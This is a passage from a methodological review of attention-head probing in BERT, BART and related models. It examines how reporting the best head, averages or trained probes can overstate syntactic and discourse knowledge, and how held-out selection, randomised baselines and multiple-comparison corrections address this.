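The minimum is harder to interpret. Every trained model has a head that scores below all the untrained heads. In BART on GUM, the minimum is 2.6 with training and 8.0 without. This shows that training moved at least one head away from the annotated trees, but not that the head has no information about them. A head that always gave its smallest weight to the correct parent would score close to zero, but anyone who knew this rule could recover the whole tree from its attention weights.

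### The same statistics for constituency trees

Huber and Carenini used the CKY algorithm to build constituency trees from the same heads. The scores below are the span scores from their appendix. For GUM, the maxima in the main table are slightly higher (33.0 for BERT and 31.8 for BART), but this doesn't affect the comparisons here.

| Model and treebank | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum | Right-branching |
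|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RST-DT | 19.3 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 35.7 | 9.3 |
| Untrained BERT, RST-DT | 21.7 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 |
| BERT, GUM | 17.8 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 32.6 | 9.4 |
| Untrained BERT, GUM | 18.6 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, RST-DT | 20.3 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 39.1 | 9.3 |
| Untrained BART, RST-DT | 20.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| BART, GUM | 16.7 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 31.5 | 9.4 |
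| Untrained BART, GUM | 18.6 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 9.4 |

The wide margin over right-branching trees is very weak evidence of learning, because even the worst untrained head more than doubles the right-branching score on RST-DT. In the dependency results, by contrast, the untrained model was easy to beat and the simple rule was hard to beat. A study needs both kinds of baseline because the stricter one varies.

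On RST-DT, BERT's best head scores 10.2 points higher than the best untrained head, and BART's best scores 13.8 points higher, so training has a real effect. The trees also overlap very little with left- or right-branching ones and align best with the output of supervised parsers, so there is less reason to suspect a trivial pattern than there is for dependency trees. Their quality is still low compared with supervised parsers. Huber and Carenini's supervised parser from 2017 scores 72.0 on RST-DT, and the best parser tested by Gessler and Zeldes in 2026 scores 79.5 when given the correct units.

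BERT's scores are also spread more evenly around the median for constituency trees than for dependency trees. On RST-DT, its mean is only 0.4 points above the median, its best head is 8.7 points above, and its worst is 7.7 points below. For dependency trees, the best head was 27.9 points above the median and the worst was 10.8 points below. The best constituency head therefore looks like the top of a broad range, whereas the best dependency heads form a long upper tail.

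The evidence for a general shift is also weaker here. BART's median on GUM is 23.4, just above the best untrained head at 23.2. With only 20 test documents, a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise.

### Averaging scores and averaging attention

The mean in these tables is an average of scores. The figure that Xiao and colleagues compared with their best head is the score of an averaged table. With $A^h$ for the attention table of head *h*, *H* for the number of heads, and *S* for the whole procedure of building a tree and scoring it, the two quantities are

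$$\text{mean head score}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}S(A^h), \qquad \text{averaged-table score}=S\!\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^h\right)$$

These would be equal if *S* were linear, but choosing the largest weight is not a linear operation. In the earlier example, "Dogs chase the cat", head A scored 67% and head B 33%, so their mean head score is 50%. Averaging their two tables gives:

| | dogs | chase | the | cat |
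|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **the** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **cat** | 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.125 |

All three words now give their largest weight to the correct parent, so the averaged table scores 100%. It beats both heads because each head put more weight on its top choice when that choice was right than when it was wrong.

Averaging can also destroy information. Suppose the layer has two more heads, in which every word gives 0.90 of its attention to "dogs", 0.04 to "chase" and 0.03 to each of the other words. In the average of all four tables, "the" and "cat" both attend most to "dogs", and the score falls to 33%, even though heads A and B have not changed. The extra heads outweigh them because their attention is more concentrated. A few such heads can dominate an averaged table whether or not they attend to the correct words.

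This may be what happened in the second layer of Xiao and colleagues' model, where the average scored 13.14 and the best head 34.53. The dialogue study found a smaller loss from averaging. With 50 annotated dialogues for choosing among candidates, BART's best layer average scored 56.2, its best single head 57.4, and the chain baseline 56.8.

In other cases averaging lowers accuracy very little. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention of vision-language models to find the page of a document that answers a question. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the average over all heads ranked the right page first 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% for an average over selected heads. The gap is only about three points, even though most of the model's heads score very low on this kind of task.

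A trained combination is different again. It is a probe that takes the tables of all the heads as input:

$$\text{trained-combination score}=S\big(f_\theta(A^1,\dots,A^H)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probe and $\theta$ is the weights it learns. Training can give useful heads more weight and give negative weight to heads that attend away from the right answer. Clark and colleagues trained such a probe on BERT's 144 heads, and it scored far above the best single head. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) applies the idea to current large language models. It trains a classifier to identify the discourse relation between two stretches of text, using the attention within and between them from every head in every layer.

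If a trained combination of heads scores high, the heads together contain enough information to predict the annotation. The score doesn't show how that information is divided among them, and, as with any probe, part of the score may come from the training labels. The mean head score can be low even when the maximum or the trained combination's score is high.

Some published averages are averages of maxima. For example, the model-level UAS in Aoyama and Wilcox averages the best head's score for each relation, so a head affects it only if it is the best at some relation.

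### Models that share one statistic

Four invented models with ten heads each show what a single statistic can and can't establish. Assume that the chain baseline scores 35.

| Model | Head scores | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | one at 45, nine at 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.5 | 45 |
| Q | one at 45, nine at 40 | 40 | 40 | 40.5 | 45 |
| R | ten at 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
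| S | one at 65, nine at 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 65 |

A paper that reported only the best head would describe P and Q identically, because the maximum shows only that some head beats the chain baseline by ten points. The medians, 10 for P and 40 for Q, distinguish the two cases. It makes sense to ask what is special about the best head in P, but naming the best head in Q as the location of discourse structure would be misleading, since every head in Q beats the baseline.

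R and S have the same mean, but no head in R beats the chain, while one head in S beats it by 30 points. The mean is useful for detecting a change across the whole model but poor at detecting a single specialized head.

Some real models resemble the second pair. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) studies retrieval heads, which copy relevant words from earlier in a long text. A head's score is the share it copies of an answer hidden in the text. The mean over heads is 0.017 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.020 in Qwen3-8B, but the ability is concentrated in fewer heads in Llama.

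Ma and Okazaki trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On the longest texts, Llama gained 2.28 points on a long-context benchmark and Qwen gained 0.89. They think Qwen gained less because its remaining heads made up for the ones switched off, which left less contrast to learn from. They infer this from a handful of models. If they are right, the two models differ in a way that affects their behavior, even though their means are similar.

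The maximum and the mean can also move in opposite directions. In *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, Luo fine-tuned BERT to recognise duplicate questions. The best head's F1 score rose from 39.47 to 39.97, while the average score of heads in the upper layers fell. Whether BERT's grammar appears to improve slightly or decline therefore depends on which of these scores a study reports.

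Xiao and colleagues saw a similar divergence while training a summariser. The best head's score rose, but the mean followed a different trend when they required each sentence to form its own subtree. They suggest that discourse information was becoming concentrated in one head.

### What the four statistics leave out

The four statistics don't show how many heads beat a baseline. For BERT on RST-DT, the published figures are consistent with anywhere from one to nearly 60 heads scoring above the chain baseline of 40.4. At least one must, because the maximum is 45.3. For nearly 60 to do so, most heads in the lower half would have to score close to the minimum, and most of the upper-half heads that don't beat the baseline would have to score close to the median. One head above the baseline would suggest a specialist, while 60 would suggest that much of the model does the same thing. A study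 could resolve this by reporting the count.

Another option is to report how concentrated the scores are. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest fraction of heads that accounts for half of the total positive score:

$$\rho_{0.5}=\frac{1}{H}\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}\ \ge\ 0.5\sum_{h=1}^{H}s_h\Big\}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ is the highest head score, $s_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on, with negative scores set to zero. The measure needs a meaningful zero. Li and colleagues obtain one by subtracting a head's attention to the relevant passage when the question is blank. UAS would first need a baseline subtracted, since even an untrained head scores about 10. If researchers subtracted the chain baseline, the measure would describe only the heads that score above it.

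The statistics also don't show where the heads are, so two models could have the same four values with their good heads in different layers. Huber and Carenini's heat maps show that high constituency scores are mostly in the upper layers, while high dependency scores are scattered across the network. Luo found that constituency scores for sentences are highest in BERT's upper layers but in RoBERTa's middle layers.

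Finally, nothing in the four numbers shows whether high-scoring heads get the same links right. Answering this requires a comparison of the trees themselves.

### When a low mean is expected

There is still a good argument for reporting the maximum. A language model has to do much more than track discourse or grammar, and different heads presumably handle different tasks. If only a few heads specialise in a given structure, the mean and median will be low even if those few track it well.

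The size of the model also affects the mean. Suppose BERT had 48 more heads, for a total of 192, as in BART, and each new head scored 10.3 on RST-DT, the average for an untrained head. The mean would fall from 21.6 to 18.8, even though the original heads had not changed. A difference in means between models of different sizes is therefore weak evidence about what either model has learned.

Huber and Carenini suggest that BART's lower scores may be partly due to its larger number of heads "diluting" its discourse information. Extra heads that capture no discourse information would lower the mean but not the maximum, and BART's best dependency head scores below BERT's. Dilution could explain that result only if the extra heads took over part of the structure that the best head would otherwise capture.

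Research on retrieval in current models supports the defence. Li and colleagues report that when Qwen3-VL-8B looks for a short text in a long document, the maximum head score is 0.416, the mean is 0.025 and the median is 0.003. More than three quarters of the heads score below the mean. Across their models and tasks, 4.4% to 10.2% of heads account for half of the total positive score. The top-scoring heads were important despite the low median. Switching them off cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while switching off random heads left it at 32.2%.

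*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores each head by how much its attention to the relevant passage contributes to the right answer. It finds the same distribution in six models, with a few heads scoring high, most close to zero, and the lowest negative. A negative score means that the head's contribution to the answer comes mainly from other parts of the text, so the minimum is easier to interpret than it is for UAS.

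These results are about retrieval, and grammar or discourse may not work the same way. They also do not show that a single head is enough. When Li and colleagues switched off only the top 1% of image-retrieval heads, the model kept much of its ability, so they used the top 5%, or 58 heads. This supports looking at the upper tail of the distribution, not just the maximum.

For grammar, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) comes closer to testing whether one head stands out. It examines the layers in which multilingual models determine the syntax of a translation, and divides each head's effect on the next word by the average effect of the heads in that layer. One head in Llama 3 and one in Aya Expanse reach ratios of about 3 to 5, while the ratios in an older model, mGPT, stay below 2. Unlike a treebank score, this ratio measures an effect on the model's output.

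For treebank scores, the ratio of the best head's score to the mean can't distinguish a separate group of specialist heads from the top end of a broad spread. BERT's best dependency head on RST-DT scores 2.1 times the mean, and subtracting the untrained mean of 10.3 from both figures raises the ratio to 3.1. The same calculation also gives 3.1 for constituency trees, even though those scores have no long upper tail. Telling the two cases apart requires the full list of scores, or at least the gap between the best head and the next few.

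Even under this defence, the best head must still beat a fair baseline. BART's best dependency head on GUM beats the chain baseline by only 0.1 points, which is a valid objection even though a low mean over heads is not.

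## How choosing the best of many heads inflates a result

Huber and Carenini scored 192 heads in BART to find the one with that 0.1-point lead over the chain baseline. With that many heads, one will score highest whatever they have learned, and luck could easily account for so small a lead. Inferring the model's knowledge from its best head depends on a second premise, that the head's lead over the baseline doesn't come from the search.

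A best-head score can mislead in two ways. First, a head's score on a test set differs from its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unlimited text of the same kind, by an error that depends on which sentences are in the test set. The head with the highest score probably benefited from this error, so its score is usually too high. Second, even a perfectly accurate score describes only one of 144 heads, and that head may not be representative of the rest. A larger test set reduces the sampling error, but judging whether the best head is representative requires the scores of the other heads.

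### The statistics of a maximum

Suppose that *n* heads have independent scores, and that each scores *t* or less with probability $F(t)$. All of them score *t* or less with probability $F(t)^n$, so

$$P(\max > t) = 1 - F(t)^n$$

The same reasoning applies to significance tests. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. Altman and Krzywinski (2017), in *P values and the search for significance*, show that the chance of at least one false positive in ten independent tests of this kind is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. For 144 heads, it is 99.9%, and the average number of false positives is about seven. Adding a confidence interval to the best result doesn't help. In Altman and Krzywinski's simulations, 40% of the 95% intervals for the most significant of ten useless variables excluded zero.

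To see how far luck raises the score itself, assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. The largest of 144 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 2.6, so the best head scores about 2.6 standard deviations too high if all the heads are equally good. With true accuracy *p* and *N* test instances, that gives

$$E[\max] \approx p + 2.6\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

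If every head in BERT-base had a true accuracy of 40% on objects, the standard deviation of a head's score on 100 objects would be 4.9 points, and the best head would score about 53%. On 10,000 objects, the best head would score about 41%. If a positional baseline scored 45%, the best head would appear to beat it by 8 points on the smaller sample, even though every head's true accuracy is 5 points below the baseline.

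Here is the same calculation for searches of other sizes, still with a true accuracy of 40%:

| Search | Candidates | Excess in standard deviations | Best score, 100 instances (%) | Best score, 10,000 instances (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head, chosen in advance | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ten heads | 10 | 1.5 | 48 | 41 |
| All heads of BERT-base | 144 | 2.6 | 53 | 41 |
| All heads, both directions | 288 | 2.9 | 54 | 41 |
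| All heads, both directions, 14 relations | 4,032 | 3.6 | 58 | 42 |

The inflation depends far more on the size of the test set than on the number of candidate heads. Going from 144 candidates to 4,032 raises the inflation by 5 points with 100 test instances and by less than 1 point with 10,000.

Luck can't explain BERT's best-known result, in which head 8-10 beats its positional baseline on direct objects by 47 points. Even if Clark and colleagues had tested their 288 candidates on only 100 direct objects, luck would have added about 14 points. Luck could explain Htut and colleagues' result for clausal subjects, which seems to rest on only 27 examples. If BERT-large's 384 heads were independent and each had a true accuracy of 35%, the best one would get about 17 of the 27 right, or 63%, which is the score the best head reached after further training.

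The inflation also depends on how closely matched the top heads are. If one head is far ahead, it scores highest on almost any sample, and its score is as likely to be too low as too high. The inflation is greatest when many heads are nearly tied for best.

### Correlated heads and wider searches

The heads of a real model are not independent. They all process the same sentences and many follow similar patterns, so a sample with unusually many short links raises most of their scores together. Luck shared by all the heads doesn't affect which one scores highest. If every pair of heads has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, and the best head in the example would score about 46% on 100 objects instead of 53%. With 144 identical heads, the chance of a false positive falls back to 5%.

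But correlation can also make a chance finding seem stronger, as Altman and Krzywinski point out. When one variable looks significant by chance, others that correlate with it probably will too. Five similar heads that all appear to track a relation may reflect the same chance result.

The search usually covers more than heads. Researchers can try both directions, several tree-building algorithms, dozens of relations and a few models, and then report whatever worked. Any choice made after looking at the outcomes is part of the search. For instance, Clark and colleagues' table includes some less common relations because a head does well on them. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* mentions tests of a dozen models, and a dozen models the size of BART would have 2,304 heads in total.

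Choices that a paper doesn't report can change which heads are selected as best. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of how researchers attribute bias to particular heads, gives an example from its own work. When the researchers repeated their selection of ten heads in one model by following the procedure in the paper, they recovered only three. Most of the difference came from the choice of reference layer, and using the original layer recovered seven of the ten.

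The same problem came up earlier in research on training runs. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that the best result tends to improve with the number of models trained, and that papers usually omit this number, which makes results from different teams hard to compare. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes estimating the expected best score for any given number of runs. The same method would allow a fairer comparison between BERT's best head and BART's, by estimating the expected score of the best of 144 heads drawn from BART's 192. This would need the corrected formula from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which proves that the original estimator is biased and tends to give scores that are too low.

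### Oracle heads and fair choices in dialogue

An oracle head is a case of circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* shows what happens to an oracle's lead when the choice is fair. The test set has 109 chats. The researchers scored BART's 192 encoder heads, both in the original model and after training it further to restore the order of shuffled utterances from the same kind of chat.

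They chose heads in three ways. The first, the oracle, picks the head that scores best on the test set itself. The second uses no annotation. It builds a tree from each head and picks the head whose tree has the highest average attention weight on its links, on the theory that a head with strong links has found real structure. One version picks a single head for all dialogues, and the other picks a head for each dialogue. The third picks the head that scores best on 10, 30 or 50 annotated dialogues from outside the test set, and averages the result over ten random draws.

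The last two columns below cover the 48 test dialogues whose annotated structure is a projective tree, the only kind the extraction algorithm can reproduce in full. All scores are F1.

| How the head is chosen | BART | BART with ordering | BART, projective | BART with ordering, projective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 57.6 | 59.5 | 64.8 | 68.6 |
| No labels, one head for all | 56.6 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
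| No labels, one head per dialogue | 56.4 | 57.2 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 10 labelled dialogues | 57.0 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 61.6 |
| 30 labelled dialogues | 57.3 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 65.6 |
| 50 labelled dialogues | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| Chain baseline | 56.8 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

With the ordering task, the oracle head beats the chain by 2.7 points, and a head chosen on 50 other dialogues beats it by 2.5, so sampling luck explains very little of the result. When the head is chosen without labels, however, the lead is at most 0.4 points. The label-free method picks a head in the top 10%, but never the oracle. The model therefore has a head that clearly beats the chain, but it is hard to find without labels.

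Ten dialogues are too few to find it reliably. On the full test set, the scores of the ten draws have a standard deviation of 2.6 points around their mean of 57.1, and since no head can beat the oracle's 59.5, some draws must have picked heads below the chain. On projective trees the average itself is below the chain, by 7.4 points for the original BART, and choosing with no labels at all works better. Those draws show sampling luck at work: a head wins on ten dialogues and then does badly on the rest. (Another table in the paper gives 57.4 and 57.7 for choices based on 10 and 30 dialogues. These match the 50-dialogue scores of two other models exactly, so they are probably a copying error.)

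Smaller oracle leads shrink or disappear when the head is chosen on 50 dialogues. The best head in RoBERTa scores 57.4, 0.6 points above the chain, but the chosen head scores 56.9. In DialogLED, a model for long conversations, the oracle scores 57.2 and the chosen head scores 56.6, just below the chain. Reporting only the oracle scores would have made both models look successful.

### Ranking heads without a treebank

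Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, use no annotation and combine many heads instead of looking for one. They expect words in the same phrase to have similar attention rows. For each head, they find the tree that best groups similar rows, and they rank the heads by how well their trees do this.

The first version of this ranking wrongly put a head that gives every word the same attention at the top, because such a head scores all groupings equally well. Li, Kim and colleagues added a term that rewards differences between neighbouring phrases, but this favoured heads where every word attends somewhere different, such as to itself. They balanced these two biases by giving longer phrases more weight. They then merged the trees from the top-ranked heads, using either a fixed 30 heads or a number calculated from the shape of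 the ranking.

Averaged over six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet families, the scores on English newspaper text were:

| Method | Treebank used to choose heads | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head or layer | Yes | 39.8 |
| Top 20 heads | Yes | 44.7 |
| Top heads, number picked automatically | No | 39.8 |
| Top 30 heads | No | 37.9 |
| All heads | No | 38.0 |
| Right-branching baseline | No | 39.4 |

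The ranking matches the best single head or layer chosen with a treebank, without using any parse trees itself. But it beats a plain combination of all the heads by less than two points and the right-branching baseline by 0.4. BERT-base scores 37.1, which is below that baseline. The ranking also works poorly on GPT-2, where words cannot attend to later words.

The 4.9-point gap between the two combined methods measures how much the annotation contributes. Selection didn't inflate it, because the treebank sentences used for choosing heads were separate from the test sentences. Choosing heads with a treebank is a mild form of supervised training, even though it changes no weights, so the claim that head scoring requires no training needs qualifying. Li, Kim and colleagues cite evidence that an ordinary parser trained on a small number of annotated sentences beats all the unsupervised methods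 by a wide margin. They also argue that using a treebank favours heads that agree with its annotators, so it could miss structure that the model represents differently.

### Held-out selection

The simplest remedy for sampling luck is to choose the head on one set of sentences and report its score on another. Altman and Krzywinski call an independent test sample the only universally acceptable way to validate a model after selection. The score on the second set can still be too high or too low, but it is no longer biased upwards.

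Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used this design on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model had to repeat the last word of a four-word sequence, and Huang scored each head by how much switching it off lowered the log-probability of the right word. The heads ranked almost the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). The five heads that scored highest on the first half had an average effect of 0.412 on the second. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029, and none matched the chosen five. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, did no better.

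The ranking is so stable that sampling luck is a minor concern. The held-out result still doesn't establish what the heads are for. The heads had a larger effect on copying than on arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant and shrank when Huang repeated the experiment with more data.

*ObserverBench* (2026) separates the stages further. It ranked 784 heads by attention, tested the top 32 by intervention on separate data, and kept eight. It then confirmed those eight on 256 new prompts by comparing them with similar heads from the same layers. Fresh data at each stage means collecting more of it, but it lets researchers search freely in the early stages.

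Held-out selection requires enough annotated data both to choose a head and to test it, and the dialogue results show how badly a small selection set can perform. It fails if researchers keep returning to the test set until something works. If both sets come from the same newspaper, the test provides little evidence about other kinds of text. It also doesn't show whether the head is representative, since a head can repeat its score perfectly on new data and still be the only one like it.

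### Repeating the search where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its first example is a BERT model with random weights, in which an uncorrected search through the layers and their main directions of variation found many that correlated with whether a film review was positive.

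The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* randomised models and see how often they do as well as the real one. For a best-head study, let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained model's best-head score and $T_b$ the best-head score of randomised model *b*. Then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Each randomised score comes from a search over the same number of heads, so the comparison already accounts for the search. With *B* randomised scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). A single untrained model therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.5, however badly it does, and a p-value under 0.05 requires at least 20 such models. Using that many is practical because they need no training.

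Comparing a trained model with randomised ones can change conclusions. Probes for sentiment on a trained BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not distinguish them statistically from probes on 100 randomised models at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers outperformed those on the randomised models. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the word vectors that enter the network and survives a pass through random layers.

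Untrained models are so easy to beat that a trained attention head would pass this test even if it only linked neighbouring words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons with partly trained models, or with models that have only some layers randomised, which would answer narrower questions.

A permutation test keeps the trained model and shuffles the annotation. It reassigns the correct parents at random, finds the head that best matches the shuffled trees, and repeats this many times. The best score on the real trees then has to beat the distribution of shuffled best scores. The test preserves the correlations between heads, so it doesn't have to assume they are independent. But free shuffling also destroys word-order patterns, so a head that attends to the next word could look impressive. Exchanging trees between sentences of the same length would be stricter,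 because the shuffled trees would keep the usual distances between words and their parents.

None of this makes the best head representative of the whole model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes errors of estimation, such as a missing correction, from a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims. Reporting one head's accuracy as a fact about the whole model is a mismatch, even if the p-value is very small.

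### Testing each head

Another approach is to test every head for significance. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, objected that earlier studies averaged a head's behaviour over many inputs without checking how much it varied. For each head and role, such as attending to a verb's object, they divided the average attention to the relevant tokens by the average attention to all tokens. They assigned the role to the head if the mean ratio over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3 in a one-tailed test at the 5% level. Some heads failed the test because their averages were above 3 only due to a few extreme inputs.

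The paper tests all 144 heads separately and describes no correction for multiple comparisons. In the worst case, with every head exactly at the threshold, about seven would pass by chance for each role. Most heads were clearly above or below the threshold, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95, so the actual effect is probably small.

A larger problem is that the test compares a head's attention to the right word only with its average attention per token. In an input of 20 tokens, that average is 0.05, so a head reaches a ratio of 3 by giving the right word 15% of its attention, even if another word gets 80%. The test also doesn't separate grammar from distance, though it does show that a pattern is consistent across inputs. On average, 71% of the heads that passed as syntactic also passed as local, meaning that they attend to nearby tokens. Pande and colleagues explain that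 many related words are close together.

Correcting for 144 tests is not very expensive. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that intervals are too optimistic when researchers scan many components and report the best, and recommends publishing corrected intervals beside the raw estimates. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates *K*. For scores between 0 and 1, an interval that is valid for all *K* candidates at once has half-width

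$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where *N* is the number of independent test instances and $\delta$ the permitted error rate. With 1,000 instances and $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is 4.3 points for one head chosen in advance and 6.6 points for the best of 144. About 2.3 times as much data would bring it back to 4.3. Links from the same sentence are not fully independent, so a real study would need more than the formula suggests.

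Bonferroni's correction is valid however the heads are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they resemble one another. It also suits a claim about the single best head better than a list of heads, for which researchers can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is wrong. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for features that a separate network extracts from a language model, and reports 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10%.

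### Control tasks

A head can also score best because it links words that often occur together, rather than through luck or grammar. If "introduced" and "legislation" are often paired in the training text, a head might link them wherever they appear. It would do well on new sentences too, so selecting the head on held-out data would not reveal the problem.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, built two sets of examples on which a syntactic head should do badly. In one, they changed the form of a word to make the sentence ungrammatical, for example turning "introduced legislation" into "introduction legislation". In the other, they labelled unrelated pairs of words as if they had the syntactic relation being tested. They lowered the rank of any head that scored well on these controls.

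Adding controls to the ranking did not reduce the top five heads' accuracy on ordinary sentences. On sentences where Ma and colleagues had replaced one of the two related words with a word that rarely occurs with the other, it improved accuracy by 9.2 points in BERT and 4.1 in RoBERTa. It also made different ranking methods agree more. Without controls, the rank correlation between methods was below 0.38 in BERT and 0.49 in RoBERTa, and the controls raised it by at least 0.1. The rankings without controls put more heads from the lowest layers near the top, which Ma and colleagues suspect reflects memorised word pairs.

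The controls penalise a head that still links "legislation" to the verb in the ungrammatical version, on the assumption that the head is ignoring syntax. But readers can still tell that "legislation" is what somebody introduced, so a head that makes the same link may be tolerating the error instead. The controls also do not correct for the number of heads searched, so they work best alongside held-out data.

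### Searches that aim to find candidates

Researchers who publish best-head tables can reasonably defend them as exploratory, to a point. Researchers have to examine many heads before they can form a hypothesis about one, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts hypothesis-generating work from its framework. The maximum score across heads is also the right statistic for the claim that at least one head tracks direct objects, provided that the margin is too wide for luck to explain.

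The reply depends on the paper reporting clearly what was done. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of attention in models of gene activity, does this well. It lists 153 statistical tests, labels 58 of them descriptive, and corrects the other 95 for multiple comparisons, after which 63 remain significant. A best-head study could likewise state how many heads, directions, relations and models its authors tried, and which choices they made after seeing the scores.

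Later papers also tend to present exploratory results as established, describing the best of 192 heads on one test set as a head that tracks discourse. BART's 0.1-point lead over the chain on GUM is a reasonable basis for a follow-up study. To show that the head really beats the chain, that study should score the same head, and no others, on new documents.

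## Heads that carry different parts of the structure

The third premise is that a model's information about a structure is in the best head, rather than spread across several heads of which that one scores highest. A head can keep its score on new documents and still hold only part of this information. For whole parses in BERT, the premise is almost certainly wrong, because combinations of heads recover much more of the tree than the best head does. It is closer to the truth for some single relations, although even for these, two heads together usually score higher than one.

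### A weighted sum of all the heads

Clark and colleagues trained a probe that takes the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base as input. For each word *j*, it estimates the probability that word *i* is the parent:

$$p(i\mid j)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^{k}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from *i* to *j* in head *k*. The probe learns two numbers for each head, $w_k$ for attention from parent to dependent and $u_k$ for the opposite direction. It learns only 288 numbers in total, while BERT's weights stay fixed.

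The same 288 numbers apply to every pair of words, whatever the relation between them. This works even though a head that finds objects doesn't help with determiners, probably because words outside a head's specialty mostly attend to the separator token. The head then adds almost nothing to the sum for those words, so the result depends on other heads.

A second version of the probe computes each head's weight from the GloVe vectors of the two words, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. For "the" and "cat", the probe can learn to rely on head 8-11, the best head for determiners.

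| Input to the probe | UAS |
|---|---|
| None (right-branching baseline) | 26 |
| Attention from an untrained network, with word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and distance, no attention | 58 |
| Attention from all heads | 61 |
| Attention from all heads, with word vectors | 77 |

All the heads together reached 61, while the best single head reached 34.5. The comparison is a little unfair to the single head, which had no training and could use only one direction of attention at a time. The result also doesn't show how many of the 144 heads the probe needs.

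### How much of the 77 belongs to attention

Some of the 77 points come from the word vectors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed crediting a representation only with what it adds to a baseline:

$$\text{credit}=\text{Perf}([B;\phi])-\text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

*B* is the baseline, $\phi$ is the representation, and Perf is the score of a probe trained on both. The second term replaces the representation with zeros. If the baseline is word vectors and distance, BERT's attention adds 77 − 58 = 19 points.

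The 19-point difference is only approximate, because the probes differ in more than attention. The 77-point probe lacks the 58-point probe's distance features and hidden layer, and its word vectors can only scale attention weights up or down. A probe with all of these inputs would presumably score at least 77, so 19 is more likely to be too low than too high.

The 19 points also leave out everything that attention and the baseline could each supply. Attention scores 61 without any word vectors, so about 42 points (61 + 58 − 77) are available from either source. Attention therefore deserves credit for between 19 and 61 points, depending on how much of the shared part is attributed to it. The higher figure measures how much syntax one can read off BERT's attention, and the lower one measures how much of that goes beyond what individual words and their distance reveal.

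The baseline for the score of 61 is 26, which comes from guessing the best single offset for every word. A probe given only the distance between words could do little better, because it would have to guess nearly the same offset each time. Attention therefore adds about 35 points over word order alone.

### Whether the probe learns the task

The main objection to any trained combination is that the probe may learn to parse from the treebank instead of finding a parse in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates BERT. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe that follows them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on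 real parents minus its accuracy on random ones.

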